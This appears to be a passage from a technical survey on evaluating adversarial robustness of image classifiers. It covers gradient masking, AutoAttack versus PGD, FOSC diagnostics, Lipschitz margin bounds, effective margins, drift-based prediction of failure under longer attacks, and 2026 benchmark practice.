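A developer who relied on ten-step PGD would have chosen the unstable network, which is about half as robust as the ordinary one under AutoAttack. Comparing losses would also have favored the unstable network, because its gap between cross-entropy and DLR is only 0.4 points, compared with 2.7 for the ordinary network. Two other checks do reveal the problem. Replacing ten-step PGD with APGD on cross-entropy lowers the unstable network's accuracy by 9.5 points, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary network. Square Attack lowers the unstable network's accuracy at least 6.7 points further than any gradient attack does.

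The problem was common at some settings. Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. The next table shows how many of ten runs on CIFAR-100 were unstable at a learning rate of 0.1.

| β | Batches of 128 images | 256 images | 512 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

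Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 removed the problem in all ten runs with β = 3 and batches of 128. The number of classes also seems to matter, since only one of six CIFAR-10 runs was unstable with β = 1 and batches of 256. Gradually lowering the learning rate during training did not help at β = 1, where accuracy averaged 28.80% under ten-step PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack.

Li and colleagues trace the instability to the attack used in training. When they replaced it with PGD using the correct label, the overestimation disappeared, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from about 53% to 50%. In some epochs of an unstable run, the network classified attacked training images more accurately than unaltered ones, a sign that it had learned to resist the training attack specifically.

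### Diagnostics and what they overlook

Li and colleagues also followed two measurements that need no second attack. The First-Order Stationary Condition, or FOSC, estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget if the current gradient g held everywhere:

FOSC = ε · ‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g

For a single colour value with a slope of 0.5, a budget of 8 and a current shift of 2, FOSC is 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 2 = 3. FOSC falls to zero when the shift reaches 8, because the attack has then used the whole budget in the direction of the gradient. The second measurement is the average similarity between the signs of the gradients at different steps, which falls if the attack keeps changing direction. In the unstable run, both measurements changed sharply in the same epoch, while accuracy under PGD hardly changed.

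FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero, as stated in the paper's appendix, so a distilled network that stops the attack completely would get a perfect score. FOSC also grows with the size of the gradient, so a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another with larger or smaller logits.

*Auto-ART* uses FOSC to screen models before running expensive attacks, and reports that 92% of the configurations it flags have gradient masking. That figure does not measure how many masked models pass the screen.

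As a remedy, Li and colleagues add random noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch whenever FOSC passes a threshold. The average gap between ten-step PGD and AutoAttack fell from 14.7 points to 4.5, close to the 4.3 of ordinary runs. They also exclude versions of the network with a high FOSC when selecting which one to keep, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the drop came from the noise.

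Even without gradient masking, measurements taken during an attack can fail to distinguish robust models from weak ones. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained to classify pictures of clothing. Networks with very different robust accuracies had similar loss curves and similar agreement between successive gradients. The number of steps before the first error separated them better, but this measures the attack's success directly. The study used only one small network design and one dataset, but it supports using such diagnostics to debug an attack rather than to score a model.

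### Why a large margin proves little

A larger margin on the original images gives an attacker more to overcome, but robustness depends equally on how fast an attack can shrink that margin. An evaluator therefore can't skip the attacks and infer robustness from the original margin alone.

Suppose that changing every colour value by at most d can never move logit k by more than Lₖ · d. The number Lₖ is called a Lipschitz constant of that logit. Within a budget of ε, the logit of a wrong class k can rise by at most Lₖε, and the logit of the correct class y can fall by at most L_yε. For every permitted image x′, this gives

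zₖ(x′) − z_y(x′) ≤ zₖ(x) − z_y(x) + (Lₖ + L_y)ε

If the right-hand side is negative for every wrong class, the model makes no error within the budget. Solving for ε shows that the distance to the nearest error is at least

min over k ≠ y of (z_y(x) − zₖ(x)) / (Lₖ + L_y)

Multiplying all logits by 100 multiplies both the margin and every Lipschitz constant by 100, so the bound stays the same. The true distance also stays the same, because the boundary between two classes is where their logits are equal, and scaling both leaves them equal at the same images.

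A model with one input x and logits (11x, 9x) has logits of 5.5 and 4.5 at x = 0.5, so its margin there is 1. Its answer changes at x = 0, a distance of 0.5. The logits have Lipschitz constants of 11 and 9, and dividing the margin by their sum guarantees a distance of only 1/20 = 0.05. This bound is loose because it allows for one logit rising while the other falls, whereas here they move together. The difference between the logits is 2x, whose Lipschitz constant of 2 gives the exact distance, 1/2. Multiplying both logits by 100 raises the margin to 100 but leaves both distances unchanged.

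*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) uses a slightly looser form of this bound to study training methods that give some images more weight. When the margins of attacked CIFAR-10 training images were plotted, standard adversarial training produced two peaks, one at small margins and one at large. GAIRAT and three similar methods (MAIL, MART and MMA) each produced one sharp peak near zero. Almost all of these methods were more robust than standard training under PGD but less robust under the strongest attack.

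The peak supports the idea that models trained with GAIRAT have logits that are close together. Kanai and colleagues instead conclude that small margins make these models vulnerable. The histograms alone cannot establish this, because a model with margins half as large is just as safe if its Lipschitz constants are also half as large.

### Dividing the margin by its slope

Lipschitz constants that hold for every image are hard to compute for a large network. Liu and Chan (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, use the slope at the image itself:

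effective margin = min over k ≠ y of (z_y − zₖ) / ‖∇z_y − ∇zₖ‖

Melamed and colleagues later used this estimate to rank target classes. Rescaling the logits doesn't change it, but it is a guarantee only if the network is linear out to the decision boundary.

Liu and Chan argue that ordinary training can reduce cross-entropy by enlarging the logits without moving the boundary. Their method discourages this by penalising the squared length of each logit's gradient. The table gives results for a small MNIST network under 20 steps of PGD with an l-infinity budget of 0.1. Weight decay is the usual penalty on large weights, and L-Softmax is a training loss designed to enlarge margins.

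| Training | Unaltered images | Under PGD | Mean effective margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, weight decay 0.0001 | 98.33% | 4.69% | 0.79 |
| Ordinary, weight decay 0.01 | 96.54% | 48.41% | 1.31 |
| L-Softmax, weight decay 0.1 | 17.83% | 17.27% | 3.21 |
| Ordinary, with their penalty | 97.50% | 87.56% | 2.24 |
| Adversarial, weight decay 0.001 | 98.68% | 92.62% | 2.34 |

Apart from the third row, accuracy under attack rises with the effective margin. The third network has the largest mean effective margin despite being nearly useless, probably because the mean covers only the images it classifies correctly, as in Liu and Chan's plots. Similarly, one adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 had a larger mean than another (1.22 against 1.03) but lower accuracy under attack (22.98% against 32.58%). The 87.56% figure comes from PGD alone, so it needs the same checks as any other.

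### Predicting which models will fail a longer attack

A short attack provides more information than its success rate. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this information to predict which models will lose the most accuracy when the attack takes more steps. For each image, they fix the original runner-up class and compute a scale L, the largest fall in the margin that the gradient predicts within the budget. They then measure how far the margin falls after one step and after a longer attack.

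Suppose the margin is 2, L is 1.6, one step lowers the margin by 1.2 and ten steps lower it by 1.8. Huang and colleagues divide the extra fall by L and call the result the drift, which here is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. The image is still classified correctly, with a margin of 0.2, but the high drift shows that the attack kept finding better directions after its first step, so a longer run may well find more.

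They tested 42 image networks that had been trained for general use, attaching a simple classifier to each. ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct answers under ten steps of PGD and 8.4% under 200, while DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 points. The rank correlation between a network's median drift after ten steps and its later loss was 0.811, where 1 means identical order. The ten-step survival rate had a correlation of −0.006 with later loss. The correlation for drift was lower when the extra fall was not divided by L (0.580) or was divided by the original margin instead (0.488).

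Using drift to choose which networks get the long attack could save a lot of computation. The short attacks took 2.15 hours of GPU time and the long ones took 41.03. If an evaluator can run the long attack on only 11 of the 42 networks, choosing those with the highest drift finds 11 of the 17 that lose at least 20 points, while choosing by survival rate finds five.

The method cannot replace the first check, because Huang and colleagues leave out images whose gradient is zero. A masked model might also show little drift because both attacks fail on it. Most of the evidence comes from small budgets on models with no special defence, so it is unclear how well drift would predict the failure of a model built to resist attacks.

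### What no loss function can repair

If a defence contains an operation with no usable gradient, the evaluator has to change how the attack computes gradients. Pintor and colleagues applied JPEG compression when running the model, but computed the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged. They also attacked the model's confidence directly, and accuracy fell to 1%.

Random or very noisy defences require averaging the gradient over many draws. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients* demonstrates this on k-winners-take-all. Pintor and colleagues averaged the gradient across 2,000 nearby images at each step and also ran the attack for longer. The defence's accuracy fell to 9%, compared with 28% under the more effective of the two standard losses.

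RobustBench does not accept models that have zero gradients, produce randomised outputs or solve an optimisation problem for each input. Croce and colleagues say that no standard test is reliable for such models.

Other defences change what counts as a successful attack. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) concerns models with extra "dummy" classes that absorb attacked images. The defence then maps the dummy class back to a real one. AutoAttack stops once any other logit exceeds the correct class's, but if the highest logit belongs to a dummy class, the final answer may still be right. The attacker therefore has to aim for a wrong final answer.

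Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack only as a minimal test, so an evaluator still has to study how each defence works and design an attack against it. Written advice has not ensured this, as Pintor and colleagues count 13 defences that had inflated robustness figures despite appearing after the 2019 evaluation guidelines. They add that a stronger attack may still exist even when none of their indicators shows a problem.

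Only mathematical verification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. The Lipschitz bound above is a simple example, and in the two-logit model it understates robustness by a factor of ten. Croce and colleagues note that such bounds often understate robustness by a wide margin, especially if the developer did not train the model with verification in mind. Verification software can also contain mistakes. *Auto-ART* cites a test suite that revealed bugs in three established programs.

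### Benchmarks and papers in 2026

RobustBench still relies on AutoAttack, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) noted in September, but it also accepts results from other attacks and lists the lowest accuracy found. *VanillaBench* (2026), a newer comparison of how much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered images, also measures robustness with AutoAttack.

New papers usually combine AutoAttack with a faster or more specific attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) selects a version of each network by ten-step PGD, then reports AutoAttack and a further attack on the full test set. The rest of AutoAttack found nothing that its two APGD attacks had missed, which the paper reasonably calls consistent with an absence of gradient masking. But selecting by ten-step PGD also led Li and colleagues to their unstable networks,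 so the final test has to be stronger than the one used for selection, as it is here.

*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) comes closer to the full procedure. It tests its defence with cross-entropy, logit-difference and projection-based losses, varies the number of steps from 10 to 500, and reports AutoAttack results. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports an ensemble accuracy beside the results of single attacks, which makes a weak loss easier to spot.

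Some evaluators save time by attacking fewer images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* runs AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images. If the model still classifies about half of them correctly under attack, sampling alone gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. A sample of this size is large enough to reveal a defence whose accuracy falls sharply under another loss, but too small to rank two attacks that differ by a few tenths of a point.
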